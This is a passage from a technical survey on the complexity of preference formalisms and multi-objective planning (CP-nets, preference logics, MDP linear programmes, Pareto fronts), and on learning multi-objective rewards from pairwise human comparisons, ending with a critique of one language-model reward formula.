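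In the earlier network for route, speed and beeper, the sweep selects the quiet route, then high speed because the route is quiet, then the beeper because the speed is high. If the quiet route is closed, the designer fixes the route as "busy", and the sweep selects low speed and no beeper. With 30 features, the sweep needs 30 table look-ups.

Applying the sweep to any other outcome, one feature at a time, always ends at this same result. Each step either changes nothing or improves the outcome, with all else equal, so the result is better than every other outcome.

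A weighted sum is just as easy to maximise if the robot can choose every feature freely, because it only has to take each feature with a positive weight. Restrictions on which features can be combined make both problems harder. If each feature takes time and the robot has a limited amount, maximising a weighted sum is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Goldsmith and colleagues note that in a CP-net, even checking that no other permitted outcome beats a given one is PSPACE-complete. The sweep doesn't help if only two outcomes are possible and it finds neither, because the robot then has to compare them directly.

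Some natural preferences also need a network with cycles. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, but also meat with red wine and fish with white. Each choice depends on the other, so the sweep has no place to start. Checking that no outcome beats "red wine and meat" is still easy, because it only requires testing whether any single change improves it. Deciding whether a network with cycles has any unbeaten outcome is NP-complete.

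### Comparing two outcomes

To compare two outcomes with 30 features each, a weighted sum takes 30 additions per outcome, and a priority list takes at most 30 checks to find the first difference. In a CP-net, x is better than y only if a chain of single-feature improvements leads from y to x. The chain may have to change a feature and later change it back, so it can have more steps than there are features on which x and y differ.

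Goldsmith and colleagues prove that this comparison is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general. It is in PSPACE because an algorithm can follow a chain while storing only the current outcome. They show that it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by turning a planning problem into a comparison.

In the planning problem, called STRIPS, a state is a list of yes-or-no facts. Each action has preconditions and effects, and the question is whether any sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this is PSPACE-complete. The conversion has four steps:

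1. Add a binary counter that goes up with every action and can't go down. This prevents the plan from going round in circles, so the preferences will contain no cycle. The counter is large enough for any plan that never repeats a state, and extra actions can fill it up if the plan is shorter.
2. Split each action into smaller ones that change one fact each, with a marker for the action in progress so that the robot has to finish it before starting another.
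3. Turn each small action into a preference. If a robot that is at a door and has the key can open it, write "given that the robot is at the door and has the key, open ≻ closed". Every plan is now a chain of improvements, and the goal is better than the start exactly when a plan exists.
4. Give each feature a partner, and arrange the tables so that in any chain the partner changes first and the feature follows. This fills in the missing rows, since a CP-net must rank both values of every feature in every situation.

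The last step makes each partner depend on every other feature, so the proof doesn't apply to networks with at most three parents per feature. Goldsmith and colleagues left open whether the problem remains PSPACE-complete when the number of parents has a fixed limit.

Comparison is easier for some simpler networks. If each feature has at most one parent and there are no cycles, as in the route, speed and beeper example, an algorithm in *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) takes time proportional to the number of features. If features can have several parents but there is never more than one directed path between two features, the problem is NP-complete, according to *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012). With several paths between features, it was still unknown whether the problem is in NP. A chain with exponentially many steps couldn't serve as the proof that NP requires, which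 must be short enough to check quickly.

A designer can also fill in the missing comparisons quickly. To prove that every CP-net without cycles is consistent, Boutilier and colleagues construct a complete ranking that agrees with the network. To rank two outcomes, they find the first feature in sweep order where the outcomes differ and use that feature's table. This takes at most 30 checks and never reverses a preference that the network implies. But it also ranks pairs that the designer left open, such as putting "quiet, slow, on" above "busy, slow, off" in the earlier example. The difficult part of comparing outcomes in such a network is therefore working out which comparisons the designer's statements imply.

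### Checking for contradictions

Finding a contradiction in a set of preference statements can be as hard as comparing two outcomes. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking a general CP-net for consistency is also PSPACE-complete. A network without cycles needs no check if its tables contain only strict preferences.

Indifference can cause a contradiction even without a cycle in the network. Suppose the designer doesn't care whether the robot takes the left or the right lift, but wants the beeper on in the left lift and off in the right one. All else being equal, this gives:

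left, on ≻ left, off ∼ right, off ≻ right, on ∼ left, on

The first outcome is better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating the two features as one, so the designer can rank their four combinations directly.

Bienvenu and colleagues extend these results to preference logics. In their general logic, a basic statement ranks every outcome where φ holds above every outcome where ψ holds, provided the two agree on a list of fixed formulas. The designer can combine such statements with "and", "or" and "not". Checking consistency and deciding whether one outcome must be better than another are both PSPACE-complete, even if the designer uses only "and". The same holds for von Wright's logic, although his own method needs exponential memory.

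The modal logic of van Benthem and colleagues is harder still. Checking consistency in it is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose "yes" answers have proofs checkable in exponential time. Bienvenu and colleagues show this by writing a short formula that is consistent exactly when a set of tiles can cover a 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ grid so that touching edges match. With n = 15, the grid has 1.07 billion squares, but the formula needs 30 features for the coordinates, plus one for each type of tile.

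Without the lists of fixed formulas, reasoning becomes much easier.

| Statements the designer may use | Are they consistent? | Do they imply x ≻ y? |
|---|---|---|
| Joined by "and"; each side lists features met or missed | P | P |
| Joined by "and"; any formula on each side | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Joined by "and", "or" and "not"; each side lists features met or missed | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
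| Joined by "and", "or" and "not"; any formula on each side | At most one level above NP | At most one level above coNP |

In the first row, an algorithm draws a diagram with one point for each statement. It adds an arrow from one statement to another if some outcome fits both the worse side of the first and the better side of the second. The statements are inconsistent exactly when the arrows form a loop that includes a strict preference. Since the points are statements, the algorithm doesn't have to list every outcome.

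This fragment is easy to compute with partly because it expresses so little. Its statements are ∀∀ preferences, so the designer can't consistently state a preference for both safety and delivery over their opposites, and the arrows between those two statements form a loop. Holding the other objectives equal removes the contradiction but brings back the harder problem, unless each statement holds so few formulas equal that the designer can list the cases separately.

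### Finding the best policy

Under uncertainty, the robot needs the best policy for an MDP. For a single reward, this is a linear programme, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The unknowns are the discounted counts y(s, a) of how often the robot takes action a in state s, and every expected return is a weighted sum of them. For every state s, they must satisfy

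Σₐ y(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′)

where start(s) is the probability of starting in s and the second sum covers all previous states s′ and actions a′. The equation says that the robot leaves each state as often as it enters it, allowing for discounting. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, there are 4,000 unknowns and 1,000 equations.

The same equations work for several ways of combining objectives:

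- A weighted sum takes one programme, which maximises w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … .
- A lexicographic order takes one programme per objective. The first maximises J1. The second maximises J2 while holding J1 at its best value, and so on.
- A minimum for J1 adds one inequality to the programme that maximises J2. If no policy reaches the minimum, another programme maximises J1 instead.
- Max-min adds one unknown z, which must be no larger than any Jᵢ, and maximises z.
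- Counting thresholds can take up to 2ᵏ programmes for k objectives if the planner tries every combination of thresholds, though that is only eight for three objectives.

A designer who wants absolute priority or max-min therefore doesn't have to use a weighted sum instead to save computation, as long as the MDP is known and small enough to write down.

These programmes may produce randomised policies. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) reports that Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger proved in 2006 that, when rewards are discounted, a randomised policy that depends only on the current state can achieve any combination of expected returns that any policy can.

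Requiring a deterministic policy doesn't make a weighted sum or a lexicographic order harder to optimize, because at least one of the best policies is always deterministic. For max-min or a minimum requirement, it can make the problem NP-hard. Suppose the robot passes 30 junctions, and at each one it can earn that junction's points for either delivery or energy. The designer wants at least half of all the points to go to each. Tossing a coin at every junction achieves this on average, ignoring discounting. Without randomness, the robot has to divide the 30 point values into two groups with equal sums, which is the NP-complete partition problem.

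### Computing the whole Pareto front

A planner that leaves the choice to a person may have to compute many policies. If the points at the 30 junctions double each time (1, 2, 4 and so on), every combination of choices gives a different delivery total. Each point added to delivery is lost from energy, so all 1.07 billion deterministic policies are on the Pareto front. If random policies are allowed, the front is a straight line between "all delivery" and "all energy", and its two end points describe it completely.

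Randomising doesn't always simplify the front this much. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states and only two goals in which the front has at least n^(c log n) corners, for some constant c. This number grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but faster than any fixed power of n, so no algorithm can list all the corners in polynomial time.

An approximate front is more practical. Etessami and colleagues show how to compute a set of policies that contains, for every possible policy, one that comes within a factor of 1 + ε of it on every objective. The computation takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε. But *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015), which studies long-run average rewards, gives a running time that is exponential in the number of objectives.

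Suppose every value lies between 0.01 and 1, and ε is 5%. Each objective's range then has 95 bands. For every combination of bands on all objectives but the last, the planner keeps the policy that does best on the last. It therefore keeps at most 95 policies for two objectives, 9,025 for three and about 81 million for five.

A designer who already knows the minimum acceptable probability for each objective can avoid computing the Pareto front. For example, checking whether some policy has at least a 95% chance of avoiding collisions and at least an 80% chance of delivering takes polynomial time in the size of the MDP.

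### Goals that depend on the whole run

Temporal goals make the MDP larger, because the planner has to combine it with an automaton for each goal. Five goals with four-state automata have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint states, so a robot with 1,000 states has up to 1,024,000 in the combined model. Turning formulas of linear temporal logic into automata can also take a lot of computation. Etessami and colleagues give a method that takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formulas, as in 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Even a single formula is this hard in the worst case, so having several objectives isn't the main cause.

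Policies for such goals may also need both memory and randomness. Suppose a robot patrols the west wing, and a one-way door leads to the east wing. The designer wants it to have some chance of staying in the west forever and some chance of patrolling the east forever. If the robot has no memory and goes through the door with any positive probability each time it reaches it, it will eventually go through, so it has to choose a wing at random once and remember the choice.

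The word "polynomial" can be misleading here because it refers to the number of states, which doubles with each yes-or-no feature. A robot whose state has 30 such features has 1.07 billion states, and with 4 actions, even the programme for a single reward has about 4.3 billion unknowns. Planners usually have to approximate at that size, however the designer specifies the ranking.

### Costs compared

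A worst-case result doesn't show that a particular problem is hard. A CP-net that a designer writes by hand may have only short chains, and Goldsmith and colleagues suggest that existing planning algorithms could help with comparisons. A robot may never reach most of the joint states of the automata for its goals. In the table, n is the number of features and k is the number of objectives.

| Task | Formalism | Cost | Worst case only? |
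|---|---|---|---|
| Write the ranking | Weighted sum or priority list | n entries | No |
| Write the ranking | CP-net with at most three parents per feature | Up to 8n rows | Yes |
| Compare two outcomes | Weighted sum | About 2n additions | No |
| Compare two outcomes | Priority list | Up to n checks | Yes |
| Compare two outcomes | CP-net with at most one parent per feature and no cycles | Proportional to n | No |
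| Compare two outcomes | General CP-net or von Wright's logic | PSPACE-complete | Yes |
| Check consistency | General CP-net or von Wright's logic | PSPACE-complete | Yes |
| Check consistency | Modal logic of van Benthem and colleagues | NEXPTIME-hard | Yes |
| Find the best outcome | CP-net without cycles | One sweep | No |
| Find the best outcome | Weighted sum with a limited budget | NP-hard | Yes |
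| Find the best policy | Weighted sum | One linear programme | No |
| Find the best policy | Lexicographic order | k linear programmes | No |
| Find the best deterministic policy | Max-min or a minimum requirement | NP-hard | Yes |
| List the corners of the Pareto front | Vector reward | More than any fixed power of the number of states | Yes |
| Approximate the Pareto front | Vector reward | Polynomial in the MDP and 1/ε, exponential in k | Yes |
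| Find a policy that meets temporal goals | Linear temporal logic | Polynomial in the MDP, doubly exponential in the formulas | Yes |

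## How people supply the ranking

Every method so far starts with input from a person, such as weights, a priority list or a set of thresholds. Advocates of learning from preferences argue that people find it easier to compare two outcomes than to put numbers on their objectives. If so, a designer could collect comparisons and have a program work out the numbers from them.

### Comparisons instead of weights

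*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) says that people can easily point to the outcome they prefer. Bianconi's master's thesis, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback* (December 2025), makes the same argument about self-driving cars. A passenger would struggle to put numbers on speed, safety, comfort and obedience to traffic laws, but could say which of two journeys was better, or that each was better in some respect.

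Both works assume this. Bianconi's experiments use simulated experts whose answers come from a formula, so they can't show how reliably people answer. To test the assumption properly, researchers would ask the same people for weights and for comparisons, repeat the questions after a delay, and check which answers better predict the choices those people later make.

The premise is more plausible when the objectives agree than when they conflict. Anyone who values the delivery robot's three objectives can rank the 19 pairs in which they agree, but those answers don't show how much each objective matters. That information comes from the pairs in which the objectives conflict, such as 100 (only avoiding a collision) against 011 (meeting only the other two objectives), which people find hard to rank.

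Comparisons can also supply weights if they involve risk. The designer can compare 110 for certain with a gamble that leads to 011 with probability p and to 111 otherwise. The first question sets p at 50%, and the next uses 75% if the designer prefers the gamble or 25% if not. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers locate the break-even chance to within one percentage point, and that chance determines the collision penalty relative to the battery penalty. But a designer whose break-even chance is near 0.25% has to judge whether 0.2% is acceptable and 0.3% is not, which may be no easier than choosing the penalty directly.

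### From comparisons to a reward

Most systems that learn from comparisons use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option x a utility u(x) and assumes that a person prefers x to y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%.

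Solving the formula in reverse gives utilities from people's answers. Suppose people compare the robot's detour with its shortcut 100 times and prefer the detour 73 times. The best-fitting utility difference is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. If people also prefer a third route to the detour 73 times out of 100, its utility is 0.99 above the detour's, and the model predicts that they would prefer it to the shortcut 88% of the time.

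For an agent that acts step by step, the utility of a run is usually the sum of its rewards. A program starts with arbitrary rewards for each state and action and adjusts them to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on the adjusted rewards.

The size of a utility difference depends entirely on how consistently people answer, which can be a poor guide to how much they care. Suppose 99 of 100 answers favour 111 over 110, because 111 saves battery and sacrifices nothing else. Only 90 of 100 favour 110 over 011, because a few people would accept a collision to save the battery. The model puts 111 above 110 by ln 99, or about 4.6, and 110 above 011 by ln 9, or about 2.2. Although nobody was asked about risk, a robot that maximises expected utility would then accept up to about a 68% chance of a collision to save the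 battery.

The formula gives the right differences only if people hesitate or disagree more when two options are closer in value. An obvious but trivial improvement violates that assumption, because people choose it readily and consistently even though the options are close in value. The designer can reduce the problem by including comparisons between risky options, or by checking the risk limits that the learned reward implies, as with hand-written weights.

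### Ties, incomparable pairs and cycles

The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for ties. According to Bianconi, the most popular remedy, apart from ignoring ties, is to count each one as half an answer in favor of each option. This moves the two utilities closer together, which is reasonable if the person really considers the options equal.

Two older extensions give ties their own probability. Write d for u(x) − u(y). One extension, by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967), replaces d with d − η in the formula for x ≻ y, where η is a threshold, and treats y ≻ x the same way. The remaining probability goes to a tie. Roger Davidson objected in 1970 that this version violates the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two answers shouldn't depend on which other answers are available. He proposed:

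P(x ≻ y) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

P(x ∼ y) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. With d = 1 and ν = 1, a person prefers x about 51% of the time, calls a tie 31% of the time and prefers y 19% of the time. The odds of x against y are e to 1, the same as without ties.

Incomparable pairs cause more trouble. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common workaround of blaming the missing answer on the person's irrationality and discarding the pair. The learned reward still ranks the two options, but that ranking comes from other comparisons, or from how the program generalises, rather than from anything the person said about that pair.

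Counting incomparable pairs as ties is no better. With the earlier scores for delivery and energy, (0, 4) would tie with both (4, 0) and (4.5, 0), although (4.5, 0) is better than (4, 0). Benavoli and colleagues showed that forcing the designer to choose between incomparable options produces answers that look like errors.

Fitting a utility function to pairwise comparisons hides cycles in the preferences. Suppose a designer compares the robot's three speeds ten times per pair, and each time prefers Fast to Medium, Medium to Slow, and Slow to Fast. The best fit gives all three speeds the same utility and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, even though the designer made the same choice all ten times.

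When the cycle is less regular, the fitted model can reverse one of the designer's answers. Suppose the designer prefers Fast to Medium nine times out of ten and Medium to Slow nine times out of ten, but Slow to Fast six times out of ten. The fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts that Fast beats Slow about 70% of the time. Unlike with a preference logic, somebody has to compare the model's predictions with the designer's answers to find the contradiction.

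### Learning a reward for each objective

Mu and colleagues keep the objectives separate by attaching weights to each question. A teacher sees two stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and says which stretch is better under those weights. The teacher might prefer the detour when the weights are 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on delivery, and the shortcut when they are swapped. The program learns one reward per objective so that the weighted sums fit the teacher's answers under the Bradley–Terry formula. It then trains a policy that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change them later without retraining.

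Mu and colleagues report that their method performed about as well on benchmark tasks as an agent trained on the true rewards, and better on an energy-management task and a simulated highway. If agents are scored on the true reward, the best policy for a learned reward can't outscore the best policy for the true one, so the better results would suggest that the learned reward was easier to train on.

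The method of Mu and colleagues still requires people to reason about weights. The teacher doesn't choose the weights, but has to imagine holding those given in the question and know which objectives they refer to. Bianconi objects that this knowledge is missing in most practical cases. The method's label for "no preference" covers ties as well as unclear cases. The procedure also maximises weighted sums, which miss the concave parts of the Pareto front, although Mu and colleagues say that preferences can yield policies across the entire front.

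Bianconi instead lets the expert give one of four answers: x is better, y is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Drago and colleagues, a group that includes Bianconi, developed this into a model that gives each answer a score. If x exceeds y by δ₁, δ₂ and so on across the objectives, the scores are:

- **x is better:** half the sum of the differences.
- **y is better:** minus half the sum.
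- **Equal:** a constant α.
- **Incomparable:** β + γ√(Σ(δᵢ − m)²), where m is the average difference, so the score rises as the differences spread out.

The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. With the values that Drago and colleagues gave their simulated expert (α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5), the model gives these probabilities for options scored on delivery and energy:

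| x and y | x is better | y is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) and (2, 2) | 65.7% | 1.2% | 24.2% | 8.9% |
| (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 4.6% | 4.6% | 12.6% | 78.2% |
| (4.5, 0) and (0, 4) | 5.1% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 80.9% |

"Incomparable" remains the most likely answer when (4, 0) improves to (4.5, 0), as it should. With a single objective and no "incomparable" answers, the model reduces to Davidson's model. If ties are also excluded, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

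Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes the model harder to fit. Suppose x is better than y by t on delivery and worse by t on energy. "Incomparable" should be likely when t is far from zero in either direction and unlikely when t is near zero. A program that fits a recorded "incomparable" by improving its estimate of t in small steps can therefore get stuck on the wrong side of zero. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly can avoid this problem. They give a procedure that finds the best fit for two objectives, but leave the three-objective case open.

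### How many answers it takes

Bianconi tested several models in a simulated 5 × 5 grid with three objectives: reach a goal, stay in the upper rows and keep away from obstacles. The simulated expert labelled pairs drawn from the 44,850 possible pairings of 300 random runs. The table shows how well one of the models reproduced these labels, using the F1 score. This score combines precision and recall, and is 1 for a perfect match.

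| Labelled pairs | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 0.68 |
| 44,850 | 0.90 |

For a grid of 25 squares, answering 5,000 comparisons at ten seconds each would take one person almost 14 hours. The F1 score was 0.96 when the expert always gave the most probable label, 0.90 when 1% of the labels were wrong, and 0.74 when 10% were. Whether this approach is practical therefore depends heavily on how often people make mistakes, and tests using an expert who follows a formula can't measure that.

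A simpler model in the thesis avoids the fitting problem but loses the benefit of four answers, because it learned almost the same reward for every objective. This amounts to a single scalar reward with equal weights. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, trained without the incomparable pairs, also learned roughly the average of the objectives.

### Which objective is which

Even unlimited comparisons don't fully determine the rewards. Drago and colleagues show that, in their model, comparisons always identify the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, comparisons also identify the separate rewards, but not which is which or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards explain the comparisons equally well.

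The model uses only the sum and spread of the differences in reward between two runs. Suppose one run is better than another by 3 on safety and equal on delivery and energy. The differences (3, 0, 0) have the same sum and spread as (−1, 2, 2), so both give the same probabilities for all four answers. The run can therefore be safer under one set of rewards and less safe but better on delivery and energy under another, and no number of comparisons can show which set is correct.

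Drago and colleagues illustrate this in a similar grid with 5,000 simulated comparisons. With two objectives, the program recovered the reward for reaching the target almost exactly, and the reward for reaching the top row up to a constant. With three objectives, the other two recovered rewards included part of the penalty for being near obstacles.

This is a serious limitation for a designer who wants some objectives to take priority over others. A lexicographic rule or a minimum for safety needs a reward that measures safety, and four-answer comparisons of whole runs may not provide one. The limitation matters less to a designer who wants the equally weighted sum, because every set of rewards that fits the answers perfectly gives the same best policy for that sum.

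Their model also assumes that "incomparable" means the objectives conflict. But people may give that answer because a recording is unclear or the question is ambiguous, and the program would then learn a conflict that doesn't exist. An interface could offer "I can't tell" as a separate answer.

Another way to keep the objectives separate is to name them in advance. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of the values relevant to a domain. Their method learns a reward that measures how well behaviour fits each value, and a set of weights for each person or agent, which they call its value system. It can therefore represent two people who share a definition of safety but give safety different weights.

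The method learns from demonstrations as well as comparisons. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Many rewards can usually explain the same behaviour. With the robot's reward from earlier, for example, somebody who always takes the detour shows only that their collision penalty is at least 27.1.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluate the method in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes on a road network inspired by Shanghai's. They note that the values in the road network are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. If the safest route is usually also the most comfortable, a driver who takes it doesn't reveal which value mattered. Because the method models each value system as a weighted sum, it would represent a person's absolute priorities as very unequal weights.

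### Priorities in a language model's reward

Developers of large language models also use comparisons, usually by asking people which of two answers is better. Bianconi points out that the objectives often conflict, since a complete answer is rarely brief, yet the people comparing answers can give only strict preferences, and the developers discard incomparable pairs. The resulting reward contains no record of where people found the objectives in conflict.

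A developer can instead write the objectives as a checklist and rank them. *EvoIdeator* (2026) does this for a small language model that writes research proposals. A second language model scores each proposal 0 or 1 on nine criteria. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a specific problem, awareness of risks, and a sound method. Layout, writing, innovation and length are secondary. The second model also explains each failure, and the first revises its proposal.

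The paper calls its reward lexicographic and says that primary objectives must be satisfied before secondary ones count. The published formula works differently:

- If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets.
- Otherwise, the reward is the number of all nine criteria it meets.

| Primary criteria met | Reward with no secondary criteria met | Reward with all four met |
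|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

The highest reward, 7, goes to a proposal that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones. If the model then revises the proposal to meet a fourth primary criterion, its reward drops from 7 to 4. A proposal that meets only two primary criteria can also earn a higher reward than one that meets all five. If the training code follows the formula, the reward doesn't express the priority that the paper describes.

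The trained model still improved on most criteria. The tests used 96 research questions and a different judge from the one used in training. After one round of feedback, the trained model and the untrained model it started from met these criteria in the following shares of proposals:

| Criterion | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 94% | 99% |
| Feasibility | 25% | 31% |
| Problem | 91% | 94% |
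| Risk | 19% | 35% |
| Method | 39% | 58% |
| Writing | 92% | 99% |
| Innovation | 41% | 47% |
| Length | 33% | 18% |

*EvoIdeator* attributes weak results on innovation and length to the priority of the primary criteria, but first drafts seldom reached the part of the formula that ignores secondary criteria. A draft that meets four primary criteria must meet the one on risk or the one on the problem. Even after training, only 3% of first drafts met the risk criterion and 6% the problem criterion, so at most 9% can have met four. For nearly all the others, the formula simply counts the criteria met, and innovation matters as much as feasibility. The main experiments compare training with and without written feedback, so they don't show whether the intended priority had any effect.

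Giving each primary criterion a weight of 5 and each secondary one a weight of 1 would produce the intended order. But training maximises an average over many proposals, so meeting one more secondary criterion in every proposal would make up for missing a primary one in one proposal out of five.
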